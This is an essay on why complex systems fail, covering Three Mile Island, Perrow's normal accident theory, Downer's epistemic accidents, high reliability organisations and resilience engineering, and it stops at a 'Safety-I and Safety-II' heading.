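# Why Complex Systems Fail, and What Safety Engineering Offers AI

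## Three Mile Island and the terms needed to discuss failure

Researchers who study why complex systems fail examine accidents in technologies that many people and machines operate together, such as nuclear reactors, airliners, spacecraft and chemical plants. Engineers started the field, and sociologists, psychologists and management researchers have since joined them. They ask how such accidents happen and whether anyone can prevent them, and after half a century they still disagree about both. People who build and regulate artificial intelligence have recently begun to use this research.

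Nearly all of this literature mentions the accident at Three Mile Island, a power station near Middletown, Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979 a reactor there lost much of its cooling water, and part of its core melted. In *Three Mile Island Accident*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes it as the most serious accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power, even though it killed and injured nobody. President Carter appointed a commission of twelve people under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate. The Kemeny Commission published *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* that October, and it remains the main public record of the events.

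### How the accident unfolded

The damaged reactor, Unit 2, had two separate water circuits. In the primary circuit, water under high pressure passed through the core, picked up heat and carried it to the steam generators. There it heated the water of the secondary circuit, which boiled into steam that drove the turbine. A tall tank, the pressuriser, kept the primary circuit at the right pressure. Water filled the lower part of the tank, and steam filled the upper part and acted as a cushion.

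At about four in the morning, a fault on the non-nuclear side of the plant stopped the feedwater, the water supplied to the steam generators. Without it, the steam generators could no longer draw heat out of the primary circuit. The designers had provided an auxiliary feedwater system as a backup, but it could deliver no water that morning because closed valves had cut off both of its lines. The regulator reported this eight days after the accident in *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979).

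The primary water therefore heated up and expanded, and within seconds the pressure had climbed about 100 pounds per square inch above normal. A relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened to let steam out, as its designers intended, and the reactor shut itself down. (Shutting down a reactor stops the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel goes on giving off heat for days, so the core still needs water around it.)

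When the pressure fell, the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open. Steam and water kept pouring out of the primary circuit because nobody knew the valve was open. Shutting the block valve, a second valve in the same line, would have stopped the leak, but nobody did so for more than two hours.

The operators left the block valve open because they believed that the relief valve had already closed. According to the NRC, instruments in the control room indicated that it had. But the indicator light showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close, not whether the valve had closed. The Kemeny Commission found that the operators did not heed other evidence of a leak, but it also described the conditions they were working under. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. Some of the indicators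 they needed were on the back of the control panel. The printer that logged the alarms ran more than an hour behind events, and at one point it jammed.

Meanwhile, the high-pressure injection pumps, a major safety system, had started automatically and were sending 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the primary circuit. The operators cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute.

This decision made sense given the operators' training and what their instruments showed. They had been conditioned to hold the water level in the pressuriser steady and to fear the plant "going solid", which means filling with water until no steam cushion remains. The level was high, which suggested too much water in the circuit, but the circuit was emptying. As the pressure dropped, some of the hot water elsewhere in the circuit turned to steam, which pushed water up into the pressuriser and out through the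 open valve at its top. The gauge correctly showed the level in the pressuriser, but the operators took it as a measure of the water in the whole circuit.

With so little water coming in, much of the core lay uncovered for long periods. Nobody could yet look inside, but the Commission estimated that the metal cladding had failed on about 90 percent of the fuel rods and that several feet of the upper core had collapsed. Crews who reached the core in the 1980s found that about half of it had melted. Steam reacting with the hot cladding also produced hydrogen, which burned or exploded inside the containment building during the first ten hours, but the building held. Over the following month, 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped into the environment, while about 500,000 times as much stayed in the primary circuit.

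The Commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged, despite the stuck valve, if the operators had left the injection pumps alone.

### Accident, near miss and hazard

The word "accident" needs some care. Thomas (2013), in lecture slides on hazard analysis, defines an accident as an undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss, and he counts property damage, pollution and a failed mission as losses alongside death and injury. Three Mile Island clearly fits this definition, since the Commission put the cost at between $1 billion and $1.86 billion even if the owners could repair the reactor. But Marsh (2023), in *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown*, an entry in a lessons-learned database on the Institution of Chemical Engineers' website, classes the same event as a near miss. His entry reports no deaths or injuries and a cost of $973 million.

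People agree on what happened at Three Mile Island, but whether it was an accident depends on which losses one counts. Anyone who compares the accident records of two industries has to decide that first. A broad definition, in which an accident is an unintended event that causes a loss people care about, suits complex systems better. A definition restricted to deaths and injuries would leave out the destruction of a reactor.

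A near miss is an event that could have become an accident but did not. The term comes from aviation, where it means "almost accidents", according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Trending of Low Level Events and Near Misses to Enhance Safety Performance* (2005). One near miss resembled the later accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a power station with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. As at Three Mile Island, the level in the pressuriser rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the injection pumps, apparently because of the rising level. But the Davis-Besse reactor was running at only 9 percent power, the block valve was shut after about 20 minutes, and no serious harm followed.

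An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox then wrote, more than a year before Three Mile Island, that the same event at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core and perhaps damaged the fuel. Both the manufacturer and the regulator investigated Davis-Besse, and neither told other plants what operators ought to do in such a case. (Whether this makes the later accident a foreseeable one is still a matter of dispute.)

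The two plants shared a hazard, which Thomas defines as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to an accident when combined with a set of worst-case conditions in the environment. Both reactors were losing coolant through an open valve while their operators held back the replacement water. The other conditions were mild at Davis-Besse but not at Three Mile Island. The term is useful because designers and operators often cannot choose the conditions that turn a hazard into an accident, but they can try to keep the system out of the hazardous state or get it out quickly.

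### Component failure and operator error

A component failure occurs when a part does not perform its intended function, so failure is always relative to a requirement. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes did not fail, because they worked as designed, even though that was not enough to prevent the collision.

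The relief valve at Three Mile Island stuck open, but its indicator light worked as designed throughout the accident. The light showed the command sent to the valve, and the mistake was choosing to display that command. A part can therefore help cause an accident without failing. A part can also fail without causing serious damage, as the stuck valve would not have damaged the core if the injection pumps had run at full flow. In a column for the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, Leveson makes the general point that a hazard can arise without any component failure, and that a component failure may not contribute to any hazard.

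Operator error is harder to define. Roughly, it means that the people running a system did not act as they should have, but how they should have acted depends on the standard used. If the standard is what the reactor needed, cutting the injection flow was a grave error. The Kemeny Commission took this view, finding that some improper actions by operating personnel turned a minor incident into a major accident. But cutting the flow was not an error by the standard of what the operators' employer had taught them. *Engineering a Safer World* cites Three Mile Island as a case in which the accident happened because the operators followed their training.

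These judgments are compatible, and the Commission's findings support both. It called the training deficient. It found that the emergency procedure for a stuck-open relief valve left out the crucial fact that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed the block valve. It also noted that managers and engineers had trouble working out what was happening, and that long delays followed even after supervisors took charge. That last finding is evidence against blaming a careless night shift. "Operator error" is a fair description of what happened at the controls, but it explains little because it leaves open why competent people in that room would do the same thing again.

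### Why reliability and safety differ

Engineers have a precise meaning for reliability. It is the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. If $T$ is the time at which a part first fails, its reliability up to time $t$ is

$$R(t) = P(T > t).$$

In the simplest case, failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, so reliability is $R(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$ and the mean time between failures is $1/\lambda$. A part that fails on average once in 1,000 hours has about a 90 percent chance of getting through its first 100 hours. Safety is the absence of unacceptable losses. $R(t)$ does not measure those losses, so assessing safety also requires knowing what the requirements were and what happens when the part breaks.

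A chemical plant that meets its production requirements for years while leaking poison into the neighbourhood is reliable but unsafe. A railway signal that turns red whenever anything inside it fails can be unreliable but safe. If it fails every week, passengers are often delayed, but nobody gets hurt because the trains stop.

Reliability and safety can conflict. Leveson gives the example of a pressure tank. A stronger tank is more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure inside is higher and the damage may be worse.

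Meeting a list of requirements ensures safety only if the list is complete and correct, and the mistake is often in the list. Adding "must not release poison" to the chemical plant's requirements would fix one omission, but others could remain. Leveson grants, in Communications of the ACM, that a failure to meet requirements can amount to a hazard if safety is the system's only goal. At Three Mile Island, however, nobody had required the light to show the position of the valve, so a more reliable light would have misled the operators more consistently.

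The distinction between reliability and safety matters less for simple machines, because most of the harm they do comes from something breaking, so better parts mean fewer accidents. Reliability figures become less useful for judging safety as accidents depend more on how working parts and trained people interact.

### From faulty parts to systems and organisations

A sociotechnical system is a set of machines, people, procedures and organisations that work, and fail, together. The system that failed at Three Mile Island extended well beyond the control room. Burns and Roe, the plant's architects and engineers, had recognised during design that too many alarms would be dangerous, but never solved the problem. A control room operator complained to his superiors about the room after an incident in April 1978, but the utility changed nothing. When the NRC reviewed reactors for licensing, it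 had concentrated on large pipe breaks and paid little attention to small leaks like the one that occurred.

The Commission spread responsibility for the accident across the manufacturer, the utility and the regulator as well as the operators, although the headline of Physics Today's report on its findings, *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*, could easily be read as blaming the operators alone. The reforms that followed covered training, control room design, emergency planning and the NRC's own oversight as well as hardware. Researchers also began to look beyond the broken valve or the man who throttled the pumps and ask how the arrangement of the whole system had made the combination possible. The sociologist Charles Perrow traced the accident to the structure of the plant and built normal accident theory on that analysis. Research on high reliability organisations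 came next, followed over the next three decades by the Swiss cheese model, the normalisation of deviance, Rasmussen's account of drift towards danger, Leveson's STAMP and resilience engineering.

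## Normal accident theory

Before Three Mile Island, Perrow had written mainly about power in organisations. Perrow (2012) recalls in *Getting to Catastrophe* that when he was asked in 1979 for a position paper on the accident, he quickly decided that something other than power was at work. Small failures had combined in ways nobody foresaw and had spread too fast for anyone to contain. He developed the idea in *Normal Accidents* (1984, with an afterword in 1999), which covers chemical plants, aircraft, ships, dams, mines, spacecraft and weapons as well as reactors. He argues that some systems will have accidents however well people run them, because of how their parts affect one another.

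### Linear and complex interactions

Perrow calls an interaction linear if it belongs to the expected production sequence, or if people can see and understand it even though nobody planned it. A crane dropping its load on a boiler is an example of the second kind, because the operator knows what would happen and tries not to swing loads over the boiler. An interaction is complex if it is unfamiliar or unexpected, and people either cannot see it or cannot understand it at the time.

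One of his examples is the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, which grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The crew felt only a slight jar, but the wreck cut the hull just where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat and leaked past a shaft seal into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. No designer had meant to link the tank to the engine room. The crew, perhaps not realising that oil was burning, turned water hoses on the fire and spread it.

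Linear interactions predominate in every system, even a reactor, so the difference between systems is one of degree. It also has little to do with how advanced the technology is. Perrow regards the manufacture of F-16 fighter planes as linear and a university as complex. His later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal* (2001), gives eight indicators of complexity, each with its linear opposite:

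| Complex | Linear |
|---|---|
| Parts sit close together | Parts are spread out |
| One part serves several others, so its failure affects them all | Each connection serves one purpose |
| Subsystems are interconnected | Subsystems are separate |
| Few substitutes for supplies, equipment or staff | Easy substitution |
| Many feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
| Controls have several functions and affect one another | Controls are separate and have one function |
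| Operators must infer the state of the system | Operators can observe it directly |
| People understand the process only partly | People understand it well |

Three Mile Island had several of these features, most obviously the indirect information from the valve light and the level gauge. Designers often have good reasons for accepting such features. A chemical plant can save fuel by using waste heat from one stage to warm another, but a fault in either stage can then disturb the other.

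### Tight and loose coupling

Coupling concerns how much time and slack people have once something goes wrong. In a tightly coupled system, processes cannot be delayed, the steps must follow a fixed order, and only one method will reach the goal. Spare supplies, equipment and staff are scarce. The only buffers, backups and substitutes available are those the designers planned.

In a loosely coupled system, people can delay a step, change the order, try another method or improvise. A university, for example, can find a substitute for an absent teacher or retract a bad decision. A chemical plant is tightly coupled, because its reactions continue while someone looks for a spare part. People can sometimes improvise in tightly coupled systems too. At Three Mile Island, the staff kept coolant moving with two pumps that were not designed to cool the core. One soon failed, but the other ran for days.

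People can loosen or tighten the coupling of a system. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once controllers could keep aircraft apart with separation rules and narrow routes. The captain of the tanker Torrey Canyon tightened the coupling when he took a shorter passage through the Scilly Islands at full speed, because missing a tide could have meant a five-day wait. Fishing boats delayed a turn, the helm was still on automatic when he needed it, and he had left himself no time to recover. The ship spilled 100,000 tons of oil.

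### Perrow's grid

Perrow crosses the two dimensions to make a grid with four cells:

- **Linear and tightly coupled:** dams, railways and power grids. Engineers can usually understand a failure in a dam, but they may be unable to stop it.
- **Linear and loosely coupled:** assembly lines, trade schools and the post office. Failures are easy to understand, and staff have time to deal with them.
- **Complex and loosely coupled:** universities, research firms and, less clearly, mines. Surprises are common but there is room to absorb them, and universities even value them.
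- **Complex and tightly coupled:** nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft and space missions. Perrow expects normal accidents here.

Perrow placed systems on the grid by judgment, and others can judge differently. The sociologist John Downer, for example, broadly accepts the theory, but his *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) describes assembly lines as tightly coupled because one stoppage halts the whole line.

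### The argument for inevitable accidents

Perrow's reasoning comes down to six premises and a conclusion:

1. Any part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and environment.
2. Where interactions are complex, small failures will sometimes combine in ways that designers did not anticipate and operators cannot at first understand.
3. Where coupling is tight, the trouble spreads before anyone works out what is happening.
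4. To cope with unforeseen combinations, the people closest to the process need discretion to make their own diagnosis and depart from the manual.
5. To cope with tight coupling, an organisation needs central control, with immediate and unquestioning responses that people who can see the whole system have laid down.
6. No organisation can fully provide both.
7. Therefore some accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems cannot be prevented.

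Counting makes the second premise plausible. Perrow identifies four failures at Three Mile Island, each of which the operators could easily have handled on its own. A plant with only 1,000 parts has about 41 billion possible combinations of four parts. Nearly all of these combinations are harmless, but no designer could check them all.

Downer makes the same point with odds. Engineers reasonably ignore a billion-to-one coincidence, but a large plant offers a great many of them. If there are $N$ possible coincidences, each independent and each with probability $q$, the chance that at least one occurs is

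$$1-(1-q)^N \approx 1-e^{-Nq}.$$

With a billion possible coincidences at a billion to one each, that is about 63 percent. (Real failures are rarely independent, so this illustrates the reasoning and is not an estimate for any plant.)

Premises four to six are Perrow's answer to an objection that the first three leave open, that a good enough organisation would recover every time. Operators at Three Mile Island might have left the injection pumps running if they had felt free to ignore their training. But in a plant where the effects of a wrong move spread within seconds, managers have good reason not to let operators act on their own theories. Linear systems avoid this conflict because central control suits them well enough, and loosely coupled systems avoid it because they have time for local decisions. Only systems that are both complex and tightly coupled need local discretion and central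 control at the same time. Perrow found that organisations running such systems tended to err towards centralisation, which designers and managers prefer anyway. He also did not think that extra safety devices would solve the problem, since they add more parts that can interact.

The sixth premise is the most open to doubt. In the book, Perrow reports that he saw the need for both kinds of authority but, after going over the problem repeatedly, could not find a way to have both. In the encyclopedia entry he calls the combination difficult and "perhaps impossible". His failure to find a solution does not prove that none exists, and a single organisation that managed both would be strong evidence against him.

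### What Perrow does not claim

Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they are an inherent property of the system, not because they happen often, as many readers assume. He compares them to death, which is normal even though each person dies only once.

Perrow classes the vast majority of accidents as component failure accidents, not normal accidents. In these, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow in a way people could have understood and prevented. He puts the best-known disasters of the 1980s in this category: the space shuttle Challenger, Chernobyl, the Exxon Valdez oil spill, and the gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which by his figures killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. He later added Fukushima, where the utility had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis.

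Perrow attributes these preventable accidents to power and money. Managers push production too hard. Investigators often have an interest in blaming operators, because the owners can then replace or retrain a few people and leave the system alone. Firms can also pass the cost of accidents on to the public. Perrow describes a large reinsurer that earned more from trading currencies with its premiums than it lost on bad risks, so it cut the number of property inspectors and took on more dangerous properties.

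This narrow category makes the theory hard to test. In 1984 Perrow expected a major nuclear disaster within a decade. Chernobyl followed two years later, but by his own classification it is not evidence for normal accidents. Even Three Mile Island fits awkwardly. *Getting to Catastrophe* defines a normal accident as one in which everybody tries very hard to be safe, but according to the encyclopedia entry, people at all levels of the company running the plant did not appear to have tried very hard. Perrow feared that trying harder would not have been enough in the long run, but a single accident in a poorly run plant cannot establish that.

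Perrow argued that there had been so few serious reactor accidents because the industry was still too young. According to Ohio University's course review of *Normal Accidents*, he relied on figures showing about 500 reactor-years of operation by the time of the Three Mile Island accident, with fewer than 35 of them in plants of that size.

### Abandon, restrict, or tolerate and improve

In judging whether society should keep a system, Perrow considered its catastrophic potential as well as its place on the grid. Catastrophic potential means how many people an accident could harm and who they would be. Airliners are in the same cell as nuclear plants, for example, but Perrow did not propose grounding them. He distinguished four groups of potential victims: operators; other workers and users, such as passengers; innocent bystanders; and future generations. From operators to future generations,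 the number of potential victims generally rises, while they receive less compensation for the risk and know less about it.

An air crash mostly kills passengers. Perrow judged that accidents with reactors, nuclear weapons or genetic engineering could harm bystanders and future generations on a far larger scale. He judged that accidents at chemical plants and on ships with toxic or explosive cargoes would do less harm than these, with deaths normally in the hundreds.

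Perrow drew three policy conclusions. The first was that societies should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, since accidents are inevitable and could be catastrophic. The second was that they should restrict technologies that offer large benefits but currently carry too much risk. He argued that genetic engineering, for example, needed tighter safety controls even if these let Japanese firms get ahead of American ones, because the public would get the same products either way. The third was that they should tolerate and improve systems that modest effort can make safer, as it had done for air traffic control.

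His later writing emphasises redesign more. The encyclopedia entry recommends making risky systems smaller, more linear and more loosely coupled, moving them away from cities and charging their owners for the accidents they cause. *Getting to Catastrophe* favours modules, which designers can test separately and which stop a failure from spreading. Perrow thought existing nuclear plants could not be rebuilt this way, so he still wanted to close them.

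Abandoning these systems is realistic only if people chose to build them, and Perrow insists that they did. He argues that nothing about technology forced anyone to use nuclear power. Corporate, political and military elites decided to build reactors and weapons, while much of the risk falls on people who had no say. He also criticizes professional risk assessors for too often endorsing what those elites already want, partly because they treat the risks a firm imposes for profit like the risks a skier takes for pleasure.

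Because catastrophes are rare, it is easier for elites to carry on as before. A toxic release becomes a disaster like Bhopal only if the wind, the time of day, the nearby housing and the lack of warning combine to make it one. The US government counted 17 releases in 20 years with the potential of Bhopal, but the other conditions did not hold in any of them.

This policy argument has a serious gap. The *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*'s review of the book (1985) points out that Perrow leaves the victims of ordinary pollution out of his count and says little about what abandoning nuclear power would cost. Coal, one of the alternatives he suggests, harms people even when everything works as intended. Comparing only accidents therefore favours coal, and the inevitability of reactor accidents does not by itself show that nuclear power is the worse choice.

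### Downer's epistemic accidents

Perrow assumes that careful enough testing and inspection can, in principle, prevent component failure accidents. Downer argues that some are unavoidable because engineers must rely on theories that may be wrong. He calls these accidents epistemic, and defines them as accidents that happen because a technical assumption proves false even though there were good reasons to hold it beforehand.

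His main case is Aloha Airlines flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet over Hawaii on 28 April 1988. One flight attendant died, and the pilots managed to land.

Boeing had designed the fuselage to fail safely. Metal straps divided the skin into panels ten inches square, so that a crack would turn at a strap and a small flap would open, letting the pressure out gently. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. Engineers knew that fatigue cracks could form around rivet holes, but believed none could grow from undetectable to 40 inches between inspections. On flight 243, many small cracks along a row of rivets joined up almost at once, and the straps could not contain the tear.

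To test its assumptions, Boeing drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as expected. It also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the design-life goal, without producing a major crack. But that fuselage was new, properly bonded and in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft dated from 1969, its skin was poorly bonded, and years of salt air had corroded it.

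No test can reproduce every condition an aircraft will meet, so engineers have to decide which ones matter. They base that decision on the same theory they are trying to test. If the theory leaves out something important, the test may leave it out too.

The case does not fully establish that the accident was unavoidable. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, criticised Aloha's maintenance programme. Downer replies that such reports conventionally assign blame, and that the airline faced few if any sanctions. But the industry already knew that bonding flaws caused cracks in some early 737s, and more cautious inspections might have grounded this aircraft even if nobody understood how the cracks would join. The evidence better supports Downer's claim that competent engineers held a false belief that their tests could not expose.

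Perrow looks for risk in complex, tightly coupled systems, while Downer looks for it in novel ones. A panel made of a new composite material is simple, but engineers don't have the decades of experience with it that they have with aluminium. Perrow listed exotic new materials among the things that make flying safer.

Downer also argues that epistemic accidents tend to recur until engineers correct the mistaken belief behind them, and that engineers learn from them. Two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up within four months in 1954 before investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue around the square windows. He argues that normal accidents are unlikely to repeat and that engineers learn little from them, because engineers already know that valves can stick.

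That may be true of the exact combination of faults at Three Mile Island, but Davis-Besse had been through much of the same sequence eighteen months earlier. Operators at other plants most needed a warning that the pressuriser level can rise while the reactor is losing water. They would have learned very little from a list of the broken parts.

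## High reliability organisations and resilience engineering

Perrow could not see how one organisation could combine strict central control with freedom for the people closest to the process. In 1984, the year his book came out, three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that did hazardous work every day for long periods with very few serious accidents. They called these high reliability organisations. The researchers were Todd La Porte, a political scientist who had flown for the US Marines; Karlene Roberts, a psychologist; and Gene Rochlin, a physicist. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* lists nuclear power stations, electricity networks, air traffic control and aircraft carriers among the places they studied.

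A second school, resilience engineering, developed in the 2000s among researchers who studied people at work in hospitals, cockpits and control rooms. Both schools hold that safety comes largely from people who notice and correct problems the designers never planned for. Unlike Perrow, who wanted to explain why accidents happen despite everyone's efforts, these researchers want to explain why there are so few.

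### Flight operations at sea

The Berkeley group did its best-known fieldwork on two US Navy carriers, the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts accepted that Perrow's idea of normal accidents fitted both experience and theory, but they wanted to know why carriers did so much better than it implied.

One officer compared an aircraft carrier to San Francisco Airport with a single short runway that rocks from side to side. In the officer's picture, aircraft take off and land at the same time, and they refuel with their engines running and live bombs around them. The crew are 20-year-olds, half of whom have never seen an aeroplane up close.

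Nearly the carrier's whole crew changes every forty months or so. Nobody on board knows every task, and the manuals barely cover how the tasks fit together. Even parking aircraft on the deck takes practice. One of the researchers tried it on the handlers' scale model and jammed the deck so badly that a real crew would have had to push an aircraft over the side. The crew copes with the turnover by training constantly. Everyone except the most junior teaches one job while learning another, and the chief petty officers, many of whom have spent years in one speciality, bring their knowledge from ship to ship.

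Landings show how the crew catch one another's mistakes. A landing aircraft uses a hook on its tail to catch a cable stretched across the deck, and each of four braking engines must be set for the aircraft's weight and speed. Too heavy a setting can pull the hook out, and too light a setting can let the aircraft roll off the end of the deck. Separate teams set the engines by hand, staff at two stations repeat the settings, and as many as a dozen people around the ship listen in. Experienced listeners pay little attention to the chatter until they hear something that doesn't fit.

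In April 1987 the Enterprise made its 250,000th such landing. Those landings had required about a million engine settings, and the ship had no record of losing an aircraft to a setting error. Experienced chiefs thought the fleet had made perhaps six or seven serious errors in twenty years, and the researchers estimated the rate at about one in a million settings.

The ship's clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. If each setting carries a probability $p$ of a serious error, the chance of none in $n$ settings is

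$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}.$$

If $p$ is one in a million and $n$ is a million, a ship no better than the rest of the fleet has about a 37 percent chance of a clean record. The fleet-wide rate is more impressive, but it depends on the chiefs' memories, and crews do not document the errors they correct in time.

Naval flying has become safer. Flight Safety Australia reports Navy figures showing that 776 naval aircraft were destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. Organisation is not the only reason, since the Navy also adopted angled decks, an optical landing system and approach radar after the Second World War. The raw counts also do not adjust for how much the Navy flew each year.

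### Authority that moves with the work

An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy. The researchers expected orders and salutes, and often found them, but not during flight operations. Events on the deck can move too fast for anyone to consult a superior. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has a duty to halt flying if they see sufficient danger. Superiors may criticise the decision afterwards, but they do not punish a mistaken halt, and they often praise a correct one in public. Officers from different units plan the next day's flying by arguing until they agree, and rarely need someone senior to decide.

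In *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (1991), La Porte and Paula Consolini describe a similar pattern across the organisations the group studied. In quiet periods, people follow rank and procedure. When the tempo rises, decisions pass to whoever has the relevant skill and the best view of the problem, whatever their rank. In air traffic control, for example, colleagues come over to help a controller whose screen is filling up, and supervisors assist instead of giving orders. When the load falls, people return to the usual hierarchy. For emergencies they can recognise, staff rehearse a separate set of roles.

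This is an answer to Perrow's dilemma because the same organisation can switch between central and local authority as conditions change. Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist who worked with the group, added in 1987 that a shared culture can replace much of central control. People who learned the same assumptions in training can decide for themselves and still act in ways that fit together. According to Rochlin and colleagues, rank also helps because everyone on a carrier knows their place in the hierarchy, so they have less reason to hoard information or undermine one another.

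The answer is only partial. The most striking discretion on the deck is a power to stop, and stopping is usually the safer course there. The operators at Three Mile Island could not reach safety by stopping, because the reactor had already shut itself down and still needed cooling. They needed a correct diagnosis. The carriers show that an organisation can give its most junior people a veto, and the air traffic controllers show that experts can take charge of familiar work under heavy load. Perrow was worried about situations that nobody on the spot understands. (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) are among those who question whether the organisations in the Berkeley studies were complex and tightly coupled in his sense at all.)

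Good performance also depends on money. The Navy once saved money by cutting two weeks from a carrier's workup, the training period before it deploys. The ship then had to finish its training during a hard exercise in mid-ocean, at visibly higher risk to people and equipment. Rochlin and colleagues suspect that another demanding exercise contributed to the grounding of the Enterprise on Bishop Rock, off San Diego.

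The group chose its cases for their good records, which makes it hard to tell which habits produced those records. Roberts points out in *Organizing for Reliability* that the researchers studied subunits, such as flight operations, that may not represent the whole organisation. She also retells a story about a gun drill with a step that nobody could explain until a First World War veteran recognised it as holding the horses. She thinks high reliability organisations probably keep such relics too. A list of what successful crews do may therefore include habits that don't help them succeed.

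### The five practices

Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld brought the field studies together in a 1999 paper. Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of the paper, credits them with shifting attention from how these organisations are structured to how people in them think. They used the term collective mindfulness for a shared alertness to detail that people have to keep renewing, and they traced it to five practices, each of which has a counterpart on the carriers.

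Preoccupation with failure means treating small errors as signs that something larger may be wrong. People in these organisations "assume that each day will be a bad day", according to Traficom's training handout *Organizing for Reliable Work*. On the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Commanders sent the airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day they commended the sailor at a ceremony.

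Reluctance to simplify means keeping more than one interpretation open. On an aircraft carrier, new officers arrive with fresh ideas, older chiefs argue for relying on experience, and together they keep reviewing the details of even the standard procedures.

Sensitivity to operations means knowing what is happening now. In the Combat Direction Center, where fairly junior officers would direct a battle, several people are "just watching", keeping track of one another's jobs.

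Commitment to resilience means trying to prevent errors and preparing to recover from them. For example, most officers and many senior enlisted men know several jobs besides their own and could take them over in an emergency.

The fifth practice, underspecification of structures, means leaving some freedom over who decides, so that the person best able to deal with a problem can do so. Weick and Sutcliffe later renamed it deference to expertise. The sailor who halts flying without asking permission is an example.

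*High reliability organizations* (2019) notes that the practices are useful partly because an inspector can look for them before anything serious has gone wrong. But it also observes that Weick and Sutcliffe leave out some factors that other accounts rank highly. The carrier researchers themselves put great weight on budgets and time at sea, which are not ways of thinking.

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, is much more critical. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) writes that organisations which followed these principles religiously have had some of the worst accidents of the past 30 years. She cites the official reports on the Texas City refinery explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. A defender could reply that the companies professed the principles without practising them, which may be true. But if every accident is taken as proof that an organisation was not mindful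 enough, accidents can't be used as evidence against the theory.

### Cook on why broken systems keep working

Several of resilience engineering's main ideas appear in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), by Richard Cook, an anaesthetist then at the University of Chicago. The essay is a few pages long and makes eighteen short claims about medicine, power generation and other hazardous work.

Cook describes complex systems as dangerous by nature, so people build up layers of defence, including backup equipment, training and rules. These defences mostly work, so a catastrophe takes several failures together. But a complex system always runs partly broken. Small faults are always present, partly because removing all of them would cost too much, and the mix of faults changes as equipment and work change. Three Mile Island fits this description, since the valves that cut off the auxiliary feedwater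 were already shut when the accident began.

Cook argues that people keep a partly broken system working. They produce its output while protecting it from failure. Managers often leave the balance between output and safety unclear, so staff decide it each time they act. They move resources to where they expect trouble, keep a way to retreat, and reduce output when the system's performance changes. Cook sees safety as a property of the whole system that people have to create continuously.

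Cook argues that every action is a gamble, because nobody can be sure how it will turn out. Investigators know the outcome, so the danger looks more obvious to them than it did at the time, and they forget that the actions that succeeded were gambles too. Cook also rejects the search for a root cause, since no single fault was enough to produce the accident. Fixes aimed at the last accident can make a system more complicated and create new hidden faults. New technology can also replace frequent, minor failures with rare, severe ones.

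The essay contains few cases and no data, so its claims are best read as hypotheses from an experienced practitioner. Its claim about root causes goes too far if it means that all contributing faults deserve equal attention. When an accident needs four faults, removing any one prevents it, and one may be far easier to remove than the others. At Three Mile Island, the core would have survived if the operators had left the injection pumps running, even with the relief valve stuck open.

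### When adaptive capacity runs out

David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University who studies how people think at work, asks what happens when this adjusting reaches its limit. Adaptive capacity, the ability to change how one works when conditions go beyond what the plan covers, is always finite. When staff, time or hospital beds run short, responses that had kept up with events begin to fall behind. Woods calls a system brittle if its performance collapses suddenly at that point. He calls the opposite "graceful extensibility", a system's ability to extend its adaptive capacity when something unexpected happens.

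People often fail to see the limit coming because successful adjustment hides it. A standard example is an autopilot on an aircraft whose wings are icing up unevenly. The autopilot corrects the growing imbalance, so the flight seems normal to the pilots. When it can't correct any further, it disconnects, and the pilots suddenly have to fly an aircraft that is almost out of control. Woods calls this pattern decompensation.

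The arithmetic of queues shows how abrupt the change can be. Suppose patients arrive at random at a clinic with one doctor, who is busy a fraction $\rho$ of the time. In the simplest model, the average number of patients in the clinic is

$$L = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

The clinic holds an average of 4 patients when the doctor is busy 80 percent of the time, and 19 when the doctor is busy 95 percent of the time. The load has grown by less than a fifth, but the number of patients has grown almost fivefold. A manager who looked only at the doctor's idle time would probably have called the clinic wasteful at 80 percent. Woods's idea covers much more than queues, since people can also change how they work.

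Woods and his colleague Matthieu Branlat described two other ways adaptation fails. People can work at cross-purposes, as when a ward protects its own beds and leaves the emergency department with nowhere to send patients. They can also cling to a plan after conditions have changed.

Units on the carriers normally keep some capacity in reserve, so that one can take on the tasks of another that fails. But Rochlin and colleagues also describe the Navy as a "can-do" organisation, visibly reluctant to say that it is not ready until well after it should have. Such an organisation can use up its reserves before anyone above it finds out.

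### Safety-I and Safety-II

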